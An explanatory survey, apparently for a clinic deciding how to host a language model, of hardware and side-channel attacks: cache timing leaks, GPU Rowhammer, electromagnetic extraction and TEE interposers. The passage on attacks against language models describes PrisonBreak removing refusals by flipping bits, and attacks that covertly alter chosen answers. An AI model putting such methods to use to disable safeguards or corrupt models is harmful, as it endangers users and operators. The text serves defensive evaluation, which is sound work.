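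**Mirage** keeps the shared cache and hides its effect. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. After the first, it holds back the whole answer until a new prompt would normally have started to produce one, and it shuffles the order of answers that arrive together. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay, so at high load Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did. It cut the success of all three attacks that Yan and Zhang tested to 0.4% or less, but a classifier given full response times could still separate real from disguised delays slightly better than chance.

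Mirage relies on an attacker needing many guesses. Someone rebuilding an unknown prompt does need many, but someone checking whether a particular patient visited the clinic may need only one. Mirage's normal setting lets that guess through, and CacheSolidarity doesn't stop a correct first guess either. An attacker with many accounts might also get one guess through from each. Yan and Zhang offer a stricter setting that delays every sensitive request, but it raises the normal wait from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

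Separate caches are therefore the better choice for patient records. Waiting an extra tenth of a second matters little to a nurse, and the clinic's staff can still share a cache for the public instructions if the developers can keep patient details out of it.

Some applications also have a semantic cache, which stores answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough. A hit skips the model, so the time difference is larger. The attacker also doesn't need the exact wording. In Yan and Zhang's tests on 40 medical topics, an attacker could tell 99% of the time whether someone had asked about a given topic. Salting the hash doesn't help, because the cache compares meanings, not hashes. The application has to keep a separate collection of answers for each customer.

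### Leaks from shared processors and leftover memory

An attacker who can run a program on the same machine as the model has other options, even if the model's server shares nothing between users. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory, also called a cache, and programs on the same chip often share part of it.

A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that has one row per token. In a processor-cache attack, the attacker's program pushes certain rows out of the cache, waits briefly, and times reading them again. If a row comes back quickly, the model has just used it, which reveals the token. The attacker needs no administrator rights and sends the model nothing. But both programs must share one copy of the table in memory, as they may if they open the same model file.

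Gao and colleagues used the technique against models running on local machines in *I Know What You Said* (2025). Measured by the edits needed to correct them, the reconstructed answers differed from the originals by 5.2% on average and the reconstructed prompts by 17.3%. Answers are easier to reconstruct because the model writes them one token at a time, which reveals the order of the tokens.

In *Spill the Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) recovered 80–90% of a secret API key from a single observation, but only about 40% of ordinary English text. The attacker has to choose which tokens to watch. Watching more covers more of the vocabulary, but the model's own work may push a token's row out of the cache before the attacker checks it.

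No single patch fixes these attacks, because the processor is working as designed. An operator can give each customer a separate machine, or a private copy of the model file so that customers no longer share the memory that holds it.

LeftoverLocals was a flaw that manufacturers could fix. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), of the security company Trail of Bits, found that some GPUs didn't clear a small working memory between programs, so an attacker who could run a program on the same GPU could read what the previous program had left there. On an AMD graphics card, this leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a piece of work, which added up to about 181 megabytes per question to a model with 7 billion weights. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy.

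The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Apple fixed the A17 and M3, its newest chips at the time, but the researchers found that an M2 laptop was still vulnerable. Qualcomm released a fix for some devices, Imagination released one for its newer software, and AMD planned an optional protected mode. The researchers didn't find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs, which run much of the AI in data centres. If Nvidia made the clinic's rented GPU, it is probably safe from this leak, but an older laptop that a doctor uses to run a small model might not be.

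## Changing a model by flipping bits in memory

A program running on the clinic's rented GPU may be able to change the model as well as spy on it. Rowhammer flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. It is a type of fault injection, which means causing a physical error in hardware to change stored data or a computation. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's right to run programs on the GPU, not permission to write to the model's memory. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model doesn't have the right to run programs on its GPU.

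### Why repeated reading flips a bit

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip regularly refreshes every row, about every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a common type of GPU memory. To read any cell, the chip has to open its whole row, which makes the cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change value.

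Manufacturers therefore build in a tracker that looks for frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that the tracker in an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, can follow only 16 rows in each bank (a block of rows). An attacker can overwhelm it by also opening many decoy rows.

The decoys take up time, though, so the researchers could open a nearby row only about 16,000 times before the next refresh. The weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 openings. Because the margin was so small, they found just eight flips in the four banks they tested.

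### What one bit does to a weight

A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign (s), five for the exponent (e) and ten for the fraction (f):

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f ÷ 1,024)

For a weight of 0.0123, e is 8, which is 01000 in binary, and f is 588. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 01000 to 11000, or 24. That multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Most other flips do far less:

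| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 806 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0246 |
| Sign bit | −0.0123 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.0084 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0123 (a change of less than 0.00001) |

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is normally around 1, an input of 0.5 multiplied by the damaged weight adds 403, making the other inputs negligible. The error then spreads through the later layers.

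The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights in a typical model. The attacker therefore needs a cell that flips from 0 to 1, as most of the vulnerable cells on the A6000 do. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16. It has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.0123 into about 4 × 10³⁶, which is likely to produce obvious errors.

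Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a flipped bit. The model stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.001, the model stores 0.0123 as 12. Flipping the top bit changes 12 to −116, so the weight becomes −0.116, which is wrong but still within the format's normal range. A flip in the scale could be much worse, because the scale is usually a floating-point number and affects every weight that uses it.

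### Eight flips and five image models

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tried four of their eight bit flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. They assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns on one GPU with error correction off, and that the memory manager immediately reused any memory a program freed. The attacker could then free a block containing a weak cell and wait for the victim's model to load there.

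For each model and flip, the researchers made 50 attempts with the model at different positions in memory and reported the worst damage. Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit, and one of these cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The test has 1,000 categories, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The other two flips hit the fraction and made almost no difference.

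The result is all-or-nothing because each weight takes up exactly two bytes, so a given weak cell always affects the same bit position, whichever weight is stored there. With one of the two harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The same attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips hit the top exponent bit of those weights.

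### From corrupting data to controlling the machine

In 2026, three research teams targeted page tables instead of model weights with their bit flips. A page table maps each of a program's addresses to a location in physical memory and keeps one program from accessing another's data.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues got the GPU to place one of their own page tables on a weak cell. Flipping a bit there made an entry in that table point to another of their page tables, which they could then edit as if it were ordinary data. That gave them access to all of the GPU's memory. Each entry records whether an address is on the GPU or in the host computer's main memory, so by changing that setting they could read and write the host's memory too.

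The final attack took an average of 63 seconds, but the attacker first has to find a suitable weak cell. Sixteen vulnerable cards averaged 4.65 flips an hour, and 9.2% of the observed flips were usable. At those rates, finding a usable flip would take a little over two hours.

Wan's *GeForge* describes a similar attack that needs only one flip. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on a workstation card. The attack can reach the host's memory only if the machine's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can use.

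GPUBreach, the third attack, works even when the IOMMU is on. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption (U. of Toronto)* (2026), it takes over the GPU's memory and then exploits bugs in Nvidia's driver to open a root shell, a command line with full control of the host.

heise online's *GPUBreach* reports the GPUBreach researchers' view that GDDRHammer doesn't reach a root shell. Hu and colleagues did only demonstrate reading and writing the host's memory, but a program that can overwrite all of that memory can normally give itself full control, so the difference is small in practice.

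An attacker who controls the GPU's memory can change any of a model's weights directly, without flipping another bit, and can also read prompts and copy the weights. heise online reports that the GPUBreach researchers could reduce a language model's accuracy from 80% to zero by manipulating memory.

### What GPUThor achieved with error correction on

All of these attacks relied on error-correcting code (ECC) being turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair small errors, and Nvidia had recommended turning it on to stop Rowhammer.

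Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer in *GPUThor* that ECC on these cards adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one wrong bit and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, in which case the GPU flips a fourth bit to correct it and continues with corrupted data.

Getting two or three flips so close together requires many more flips overall. GPUHammer had opened the target's neighbour no more often than each decoy. GPUThor opens it far more often, up to 110,000 times per refresh period, and still gets past the tracker. The researchers ran both methods on four banks of each card with ECC off:

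| Card | GPUHammer flips | GPUThor flips | GPUThor double flips within 16 bytes | Also tested with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | Yes |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | No |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | No |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | No |

They also found two triple flips on the A5000.

The researchers could turn ECC on for only one of the four cards, the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't allow it. With ECC on, they caused crashes and gained full control of the host. News reports differ on these results, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the attack opened a root shell on all four cards with ECC enabled.

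With ECC on, they caused 94 double flips that the A6000 detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip that it didn't flag as uncorrectable. The triple flip let them open a root shell even with the IOMMU on. They could also exploit double flips, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after it detects such an error. An attacker needs less than a millisecond of that time to change their own permissions in the host's memory using a corrupted page table. This method requires the IOMMU to be off, and 26 of the 94 double flips were in suitable positions.

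ECC still made the attack much slower. On the A6000, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes without ECC. With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find usable flips and then less than two minutes to gain access to memory. They also had the GPU to themselves. The result proves that an attacker can beat ECC, but the evidence comes from one card, and the method that works with the IOMMU on depended on a single triple flip.

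Crashing the card is easier. Lin and colleagues caused roughly one uncorrectable error an hour, whereas CyberInsider and The Next Web report one every two hours. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At the hourly rate, the card would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day if each reset took 18 minutes, as the researchers assume. Within 18 hours, the A6000 had also marked itself as faulty enough to qualify for replacement.

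### Which memory showed no flips

All the flips in these GPU studies occurred on GDDR6 cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Hu and colleagues caused flips on 16 of 17 A6000s but on none of eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. GPUThor caused none on several other models, including the L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A10. The A10 is also an Ampere card and, according to OSG (2026), a US research computing group, uses GDDR6, so memory type alone is not enough to judge whether a card is vulnerable.

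Many data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory in layers. GPUThor caused no flips on an A30, which has HBM2, and GPUHammer caused none on an A100, which has HBM2e. According to CyberInsider, Nvidia also says the tested GDDR6X and HBM2e devices showed no flips. The Next Web also reports no flips in GDDR7, but GPUThor lists no GDDR7 card among those tested.

GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each unaffected GPU model, using methods developed for a different set of cards. That is very little testing for chips that run so much of the world's AI. HBM2 isn't immune to Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues cite tests on specialised equipment in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 row openings.

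*GPU Memory Exploits*, a website by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams about their work, suggests that error correction inside the memory of the A100 and H100 probably hides single bit flips. If so, a stronger attack that causes several flips close together might still work.

The Next Web also repeats a report that GPUThor's takeover could work on the A100. The researchers argue that the A100's error correction would miss a triple flip, but they didn't cause any flips on an A100. The clinic can reasonably prefer a card with HBM, as long as it doesn't treat the lack of published attacks as proof that the card is safe.

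### Attacks aimed at language models

An image model whose accuracy has dropped to chance is easy to notice. Most of the attacks designed for language models are meant to make a change that is more useful to the attacker or less obvious.

*PrisonBreak*, by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, describes an attack that removes a model's refusals by flipping 5 to 25 bits. The attacker can then make a harmful request in plain words, without a jailbreak. Across ten open-weight models, the attack succeeded 80–98% of the time and had little effect on the models' ordinary abilities. The researchers also used Rowhammer to flip the bits on a GPU with GDDR6 memory, where the attack succeeded 69–91% of the time on five models.

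*SBFA* (2025) flipped one well-chosen bit in language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which reduced their accuracy on standard tests to below the level of guessing. The attack worked on bfloat16 and 8-bit integer weights, and it kept the changed weight within the normal range for its layer. An 8-bit format therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who knows which weight matters most, although it limits the damage a random flip can do.

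Three other attacks have different goals. *SilentStriker* makes a model's answers worse while keeping them fluent, so that users are less likely to suspect a fault. *TFL* (February 2026) is meant to change the answers to chosen prompts and leave the rest mostly unchanged. That would be especially dangerous for the clinic, because the assistant could give a wrong dose for one drug and still pass every other test. The Groundhog attack (August 2026) makes the model generate output endlessly, which ties up the GPU and delays other users. A limit on answer length would contain much of that damage.

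*PrisonBreak* and *SBFA* require a copy of the weights, because the attacker has to work out how each bit affects the answers. The clinic's model is open-weight, so an attacker can easily get a copy. If the clinic had fine-tuned its model privately, bits chosen from the public version might not have the same effect.

Researchers can test such an attack by changing the chosen bits in software. This is a sound way to measure how the flips would affect the model, but it can't show whether those bits would flip in a real memory chip.

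### Does the right bit land on a weak cell?

To change a particular bit with Rowhammer, the attacker has to get it onto a cell that will flip. They can't move the weak cells, but they may be able to influence where the model loads. A rough estimate of the number of suitable positions is

N = (M ÷ s) × dᵏ

Here M is the size of the memory, s is the smallest step by which the attacker can move the model, d is the share of bits that will flip, and k is the number of exact bits the attacker needs. The memory manager in the GPUHammer experiment works in steps of 256 bytes, which gives about 201 million positions on a 48 GB card. These are the results for the A6000:

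| Attack | Flips per GB | Share of bits that flip | Positions for one exact bit | Positions for two exact bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | 1 in 537 million | 0.4 | Almost 0 |
| GDDRHammer (average card) | 1,032 | 1 in 8.3 million | 24 | 0.000003 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | 1 in 75,000 | 2,700 | 0.04 |

The estimate assumes that weak cells are spread evenly, that each can flip in the direction the attacker needs, and that the whole model moves as one block. It also ignores the space the model takes up, so the real number of positions would be lower. Even so, an attack that needs one exact bit, such as *SBFA*, has clearly gone from unlikely to fairly plausible in a year, at least on this card with ECC off, though one that needs even two exact bits would usually fail.

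That doesn't necessarily rule out an attack with 25 flips, because the attacker doesn't need one particular set of 25 bits. They can find the weak cells first, then search for a harmful combination among the bits those cells could change. They may also be able to place different parts of the model separately. The GPUHammer attack was easier still, because flipping the top exponent bit of almost any important weight was enough. GPUHammer cites earlier simulations in which nearly half of a model's weights were vulnerable to a single harmful flip.

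Attacks on page tables largely avoid the problem. The attacker can fill memory with page-table entries so that a weak cell is likely to hold one. A single usable flip then gives access to every weight. An attacker who wanted to make 25 precise changes to the clinic's model would therefore probably do better to take over the GPU's memory than to flip bits in the weights one by one.

### How much the defences help

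ECC is worth turning on wherever the card supports it. It repairs the isolated flips used in all the attacks before GPUThor, and it turns most of GPUThor's double flips into crashes, which an operator will notice. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed AI tasks by 3–10% and reduced the card's usable memory by about 6.5%. ECC is often off by default, and a customer who rents a GPU may not have permission to turn it on.

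ECC can also help reveal an attack. A GPU counts the errors it corrects. An attacker spends days looking for usable flips, and a sudden rise in the count during that time should alert the operator. The count isn't completely reliable, because it largely stops rising after a few thousand errors, and the GPU records a miscorrected triple flip as an ordinary corrected error.

**The IOMMU** protects the host but not the model. It stops GeForge from reaching the host's memory and blocks the GPUThor method that relies on double flips, but GPUBreach can get around it. An attacker who has taken over the GPU's memory can change the model's weights whether or not the IOMMU is on. OSG relays Nvidia's August 2026 advice to use the IOMMU with ECC rather than rely on ECC alone. A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

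**Weight checksums** can catch changes that ECC misses. The server computes a hash of the weights when it loads the model and regularly checks that the weights in memory still match. The signature on a downloaded model file can't detect these changes, because the bits flip after loading. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, which an A6000 can read in about 21 milliseconds at its full bandwidth of 768 GB per second. Computing the hash would take longer, but a check every minute should still be practical.

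A checksum would detect *SBFA*'s single flip, which a search for unusually large weights would miss. But it doesn't protect page tables, and the model may give wrong answers until the next check. An attacker who controls the host could also turn the check off or fake its result, so a separate machine should at least raise an alarm if the results stop arriving.

**An unshared GPU** keeps other customers' programs away from the clinic's memory. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides a card's memory between customers, also stops different customers' data from sharing a memory bank, which GPUHammer requires. Neither measure helps if the attacker's code is already running on the clinic's side, for example in a malicious package like those that spread through LiteLLM. Such code could use Rowhammer to go from limited permissions to full control of the machine. The clinic should therefore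 avoid running untrusted code on the same GPU as the model, even if no other customer uses the card.

**Memory isolation** would keep page tables physically far from any memory that users control. Hu and colleagues recommend this, and suggest making it less predictable where data is placed so that attackers can't easily put a page table on a weak cell. Isolation is difficult because rows with nearby addresses aren't always neighbours on the chip. The clinic can't make this change itself and would have to wait for Nvidia to do it. It would also need new hardware to get memory that counts how often each row opens and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

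## Attacks by whoever controls the hardware

A Rowhammer attacker has to reach the model's memory through software. Someone with physical access to the machine, such as a camera's owner or a cloud company's technician, can open the case and attach a measuring instrument, or insert a device between the processor and its memory.

### How emissions reveal a weight

A chip uses a little power whenever a stored bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, and the changing current gives off a weak electromagnetic signal. More changes usually make a stronger signal, so the signal depends slightly on the numbers the chip is processing.

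A neuron keeps a running total as it adds up its weighted inputs. Suppose the total is 5, which is 00101 in binary, and the attacker knows the next input but not the next weight. For each possible weight, they can work out the new total and count the bits that would change:

| Possible weight | Changes if the input is 1 | Changes if the input is 2 | Changes if the input is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
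| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the signal gets steadily stronger from input 1 to input 3, the weight is probably 2. The attacker then also knows the new total and can start on the next weight.

Real recordings are mostly noise, so the attacker needs many of them, made with different inputs. For each possible value of a weight, they calculate the correlation (ρ) between the predicted changes and the recorded signal, and keep the value with the highest correlation. The number of recordings needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², so if extra noise halves the correlation, the attacker needs about four times as many.

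Finding a network's structure is easier because the type and size of a layer affect the whole shape of the signal. The attacker can run layers of known design on the same kind of chip and look for the closest match to the target's signal.

### BarraCUDA and TPUXtract

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered model weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones. The researchers removed the heat sink, placed a small probe beside capacitors near the chip, and recorded the signal with an oscilloscope that took 10 billion samples a second. The attacker in the study already knows the model's structure and has an identical device to practise on.

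The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to line them up | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

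A 16-bit weight could take 35,330 values between −5 and 5, and the researchers counted it as recovered when the true value ranked first.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovers a model's structure, but not its weights, from Google's Edge TPU, a low-power AI chip whose internal design is secret. The researchers used a commercial probe station with a motorised table to scan the chip for the spot with the strongest signal. Each layer had 5,530 possible configurations. The researchers ran candidates on the device to generate reference signals, then picked the best match, which took about three hours per layer.

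Average accuracy across 18 real models was 99.91%. A typical error was to report 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. However, 17 of the 18 models had branches that rejoin later in the network, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess correctly which layers fed into each junction, so the score does not account for errors in those guesses. At three hours a layer, the attack would take three and a half days on the smallest model (28 layers) and about a month on the largest (242 layers).

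### Could this work on a language model?

BarraCUDA recovered only a small part of EfficientNet-B0, which has about 5 million weights. Analysing each weight takes six minutes, so analysing all of them one at a time would take 57 years. At the same rate, a language model with 8 billion weights would take about 91,000 years, or nine years with 10,000 analyses running at once.

Analysing the recordings is a bigger obstacle than collecting them. Horvath and colleagues expect that deeper layers with 16-bit weights wouldn't need more recordings, since one recording can cover the whole network. But the recordings would be longer. If a language model takes 50 milliseconds to generate a token, one recording at the BarraCUDA sampling rate would have 500 million samples. Twenty million recordings would take about 12 days to make and, at one byte per sample, would fill 10 petabytes.

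These estimates are probably too low for a data-centre GPU. The two Jetson chips have one and eight processing blocks, while a large GPU has more than a hundred working at the same time. An attacker might need several probes to cover them. The attacker also has to recover the layers in order, because each layer's inputs are calculated from the weights already recovered for earlier layers, so early mistakes carry forward.

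Storing weights in 8 bits creates another difficulty for the attacker, because in most layers the Orin Nano combines four weights in a single step. The attacker therefore faces 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values. The researchers avoided this problem on a single dense layer, the type that makes up most of a language model, by choosing inputs that were zero for three of the four weights. They haven't shown that an attacker can produce such inputs deep inside a network.

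They think a well-funded company or state could extract all of EfficientNet-B0. For a model a thousand times larger, breaking into the network or bribing an employee looks far easier. Recent work hasn't extended weight extraction to models that large. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey published in July 2026, cites BarraCUDA as evidence that closed-source GPU software is vulnerable, but BarraCUDA still covers only small image models. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues use the Edge TPU's emissions to recover a model's inputs, not its weights. Input recovery matters more than weight theft to a clinic that runs a public model on private patient scans.

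Manufacturers can shield the chip, add noise or shuffle the order of the multiplications, though some of these measures slow the model down. After BarraCUDA, Nvidia advised preventing physical access, which a company can't do once it has sold the device.

### What confidential computing promises

A cloud customer can't keep the operator away from the server. Ordinary encryption can't hide a user's question from the operator, because the processor has to work on the original text. Confidential computing decrypts data only inside the processor, which encrypts everything it writes to the memory modules and stops the operator's software from reading it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software copy of a computer. Some Nvidia GPUs have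 a similar mode.

The clinic also needs proof that the machine is in this mode, which attestation provides. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads, then signs a statement of the hash and its own security settings with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The clinic's application checks the statement before sending the question over an encrypted connection that should end inside the protected machine. Someone who steals the signing key can produce the same statement for a machine with no protection.

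Large AI services have begun to rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs). *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, lists Meta's AI features in WhatsApp, Google's generative AI and Microsoft's Azure cloud among their users, and cites Anthropic's work on running models inside TEEs.

### Cheap devices between the processor and memory

In 2025, two groups of researchers broke these protections with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between the processor and a memory module. Several of the same people produced a third design in 2026.

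| Attack | Memory type | Cost | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory addresses | Reads SGX-protected memory and defeats SEV attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data | Steals an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data | Steals attestation keys for SGX and TDX |
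| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Discards new data | Takes over a TDX machine and forges attestation |

The recording attacks work because the encryption is deterministic:

encrypted data = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker who learns what one encrypted block stands for can recognise it later, and so can build a dictionary without the key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption, which Intel gave up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. AI needs the extra memory, because even a 16-gigabyte model would not have fitted in the older design.

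The TEE.fail researchers stole a signing key by watching the processor sign one statement. The signing program looks up precomputed values, and a few bits of the key determine which value it fetches. The researchers recognised the values in their encrypted form, which let them recover the key a few bits at a time. They built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. WireTap had used much the same attack on older servers, and took the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

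Battering RAM both reads and alters memory traffic. The interposer redirects one memory address to the data at another, so the processor decrypts protected memory for the attacker. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, says that maintenance staff or a government with access to the data centre could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The trade publication SecurityWeek adds that the attacker needs only brief access, and that someone could fit the interposer during manufacture or shipping.

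The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) works because the processor doesn't check whether the encrypted data it reads from memory is the latest version. If the interposer discards a write, the processor reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but DDRop's runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (SC Media, *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*), which a hostile cloud company already has.

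For AI, the forged statements are the most worrying result. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen key to run a language model's chat interface without any protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation checks, by presenting a GPU statement from a different computer as their own. A dishonest operator can therefore take a key from one machine and use it to forge statements for others, without fitting an interposer to every server. The clinic would see a valid signature while the operator read every question.

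Attestation has also failed without soldering. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker silently diverted a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised machine. The client checked a real attestation statement, but it described the wrong computer. None of the seven ways of tying the statement to the connection prevented this, and the flaw affected Meta's system for WhatsApp. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware described an attack called Fabricked, in which a cloud host skips a step in an AMD server's start-up firmware and can then read protected memory and forge attestation. Flaws like this one are in software, which the manufacturer can update.

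### TDXRay: reading prompts from outside

A hostile host can learn what a protected machine is doing even if encryption and attestation both work. The host still controls which memory the machine may use and when it runs, and the two share the processor's caches. Hornetz and colleagues combined these forms of access to record, in order, which small blocks of memory a TDX machine accesses.

They used it to watch a language model's tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a large table, so the locations it reads reveal the prompt, much as in the earlier processor-cache attacks. Unlike those attacks, this one doesn't require the attacker and victim to share a copy of a file.

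The host first has to find where the table is, which took about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts of its own. The positions then stay the same until the program restarts. After that, the researchers needed to see each prompt only once. They tested 500 single-sentence questions on each of two small models, and used another language model to tidy up the recovered text:

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
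| Average similarity to the real prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows come from a separate test, which used 500 invented personal profiles and skipped the tidying. Tokenizing a question took a fraction of a second even under attack, so a user would hardly notice.

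Running the model on a protected GPU wouldn't help, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. Fine-tuning the model privately wouldn't help much either, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary, and fine-tuned models usually keep the public one. The test favoured the attacker in some respects, since it covered only llama.cpp, on a virtual machine with one processor core and one prompt at a time. A busy service would produce a more confusing record.

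Application developers can fix this leak, unlike the interposer attacks. The researchers built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and found its speed acceptable. They warn that the same attack could also recover a model's answers, so protecting only the tokenizer's input isn't enough.

### "Outside the threat model"

Intel and AMD accept the findings but have mostly declined to fix the problems. Both companies say that their threat models, the lists of attackers a product is supposed to stop, exclude people with physical access. Intel points out that it said so in 2021, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position for newer memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that no mitigation is planned. AMD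 treats side channels the same way. Its response to the TDXRay research, *TDXRay* (2026), calls the techniques known and out of scope, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

Some recent Intel Xeon processors have an integrity mode that helps against redirected addresses, the method Battering RAM uses. It wouldn't stop an interposer that only records, and it may not stop DDRop, because the old data was valid when the processor wrote it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

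Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on whom the customer is trying to keep out. If the clinic rents from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers who break into the company's management software, the exclusion is reasonable enough. Those hackers can't physically tamper with the hardware, and the company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. The clinic would still need to deal with TDXRay, which such hackers could use.

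The exclusion makes much less sense when the customer doesn't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anybody join with a server in their own home, provided it passes attestation. The operator then has unlimited time alone with the hardware and may stand to make money from an attack. A messaging company that promises that even its own staff can't read users' AI requests is in a similar position, although its servers are in guarded buildings. A court or a government could also order the company to cooperate. In all these cases, the only thing the attacker still needs may be a device that costs less than $200.

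Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls the processors they rely on, which owners can show during attestation. Some of the blockchain networks now check that a server is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only listed processors. These checks should stop a hobbyist with an interposer at home, but they require trusting the cloud company again, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary.

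### Alternatives that don't rely on the chip

Cryptography can in principle hide a prompt from the server that processes it. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) compare the options by the strict standard that only the client can read the prompt and the answer. They recommend TEEs for large-scale use today, then designs that add cryptography to reduce the need to trust the hardware, and eventually fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

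Secret sharing, one of the simpler cryptographic techniques, shows why this has a high overhead. Suppose the clinic wants to multiply the private number 3 by a weight of 2. It splits 3 into 10 and −7 and sends each part to a different server. The servers return 20 and −14, which add up to the correct answer, 6, and neither server has seen the 3. But a neural network also needs non-linear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. If each server did this to its own part, they would return 10 and 0, which add up to 10 instead of 3. To get the right result, the servers have to exchange extra messages at every such step in the network, and again for every token of the answer. Andreoletti and colleagues name non-linear layers and token-by-token writing as two of the main bottlenecks.

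The clinic's practical choice is probably between a TEE at a cloud company it already has some reason to trust and a server in its own locked room. Using its own server removes the outside operator, but the clinic then has to guard the room and maintain the machine, and its own technician becomes the person with physical access. A TEE is worth having in either place because it blocks the easy ways of reading memory, and installing hardware is much riskier for an attacker than typing a command.

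### Physical damage

Someone who only wants to stop the assistant doesn't need any of this equipment. They can cut a cable or set fire to the building, and an army can bomb it. Encrypted memory, attestation and prompt filters are no use against such attacks.

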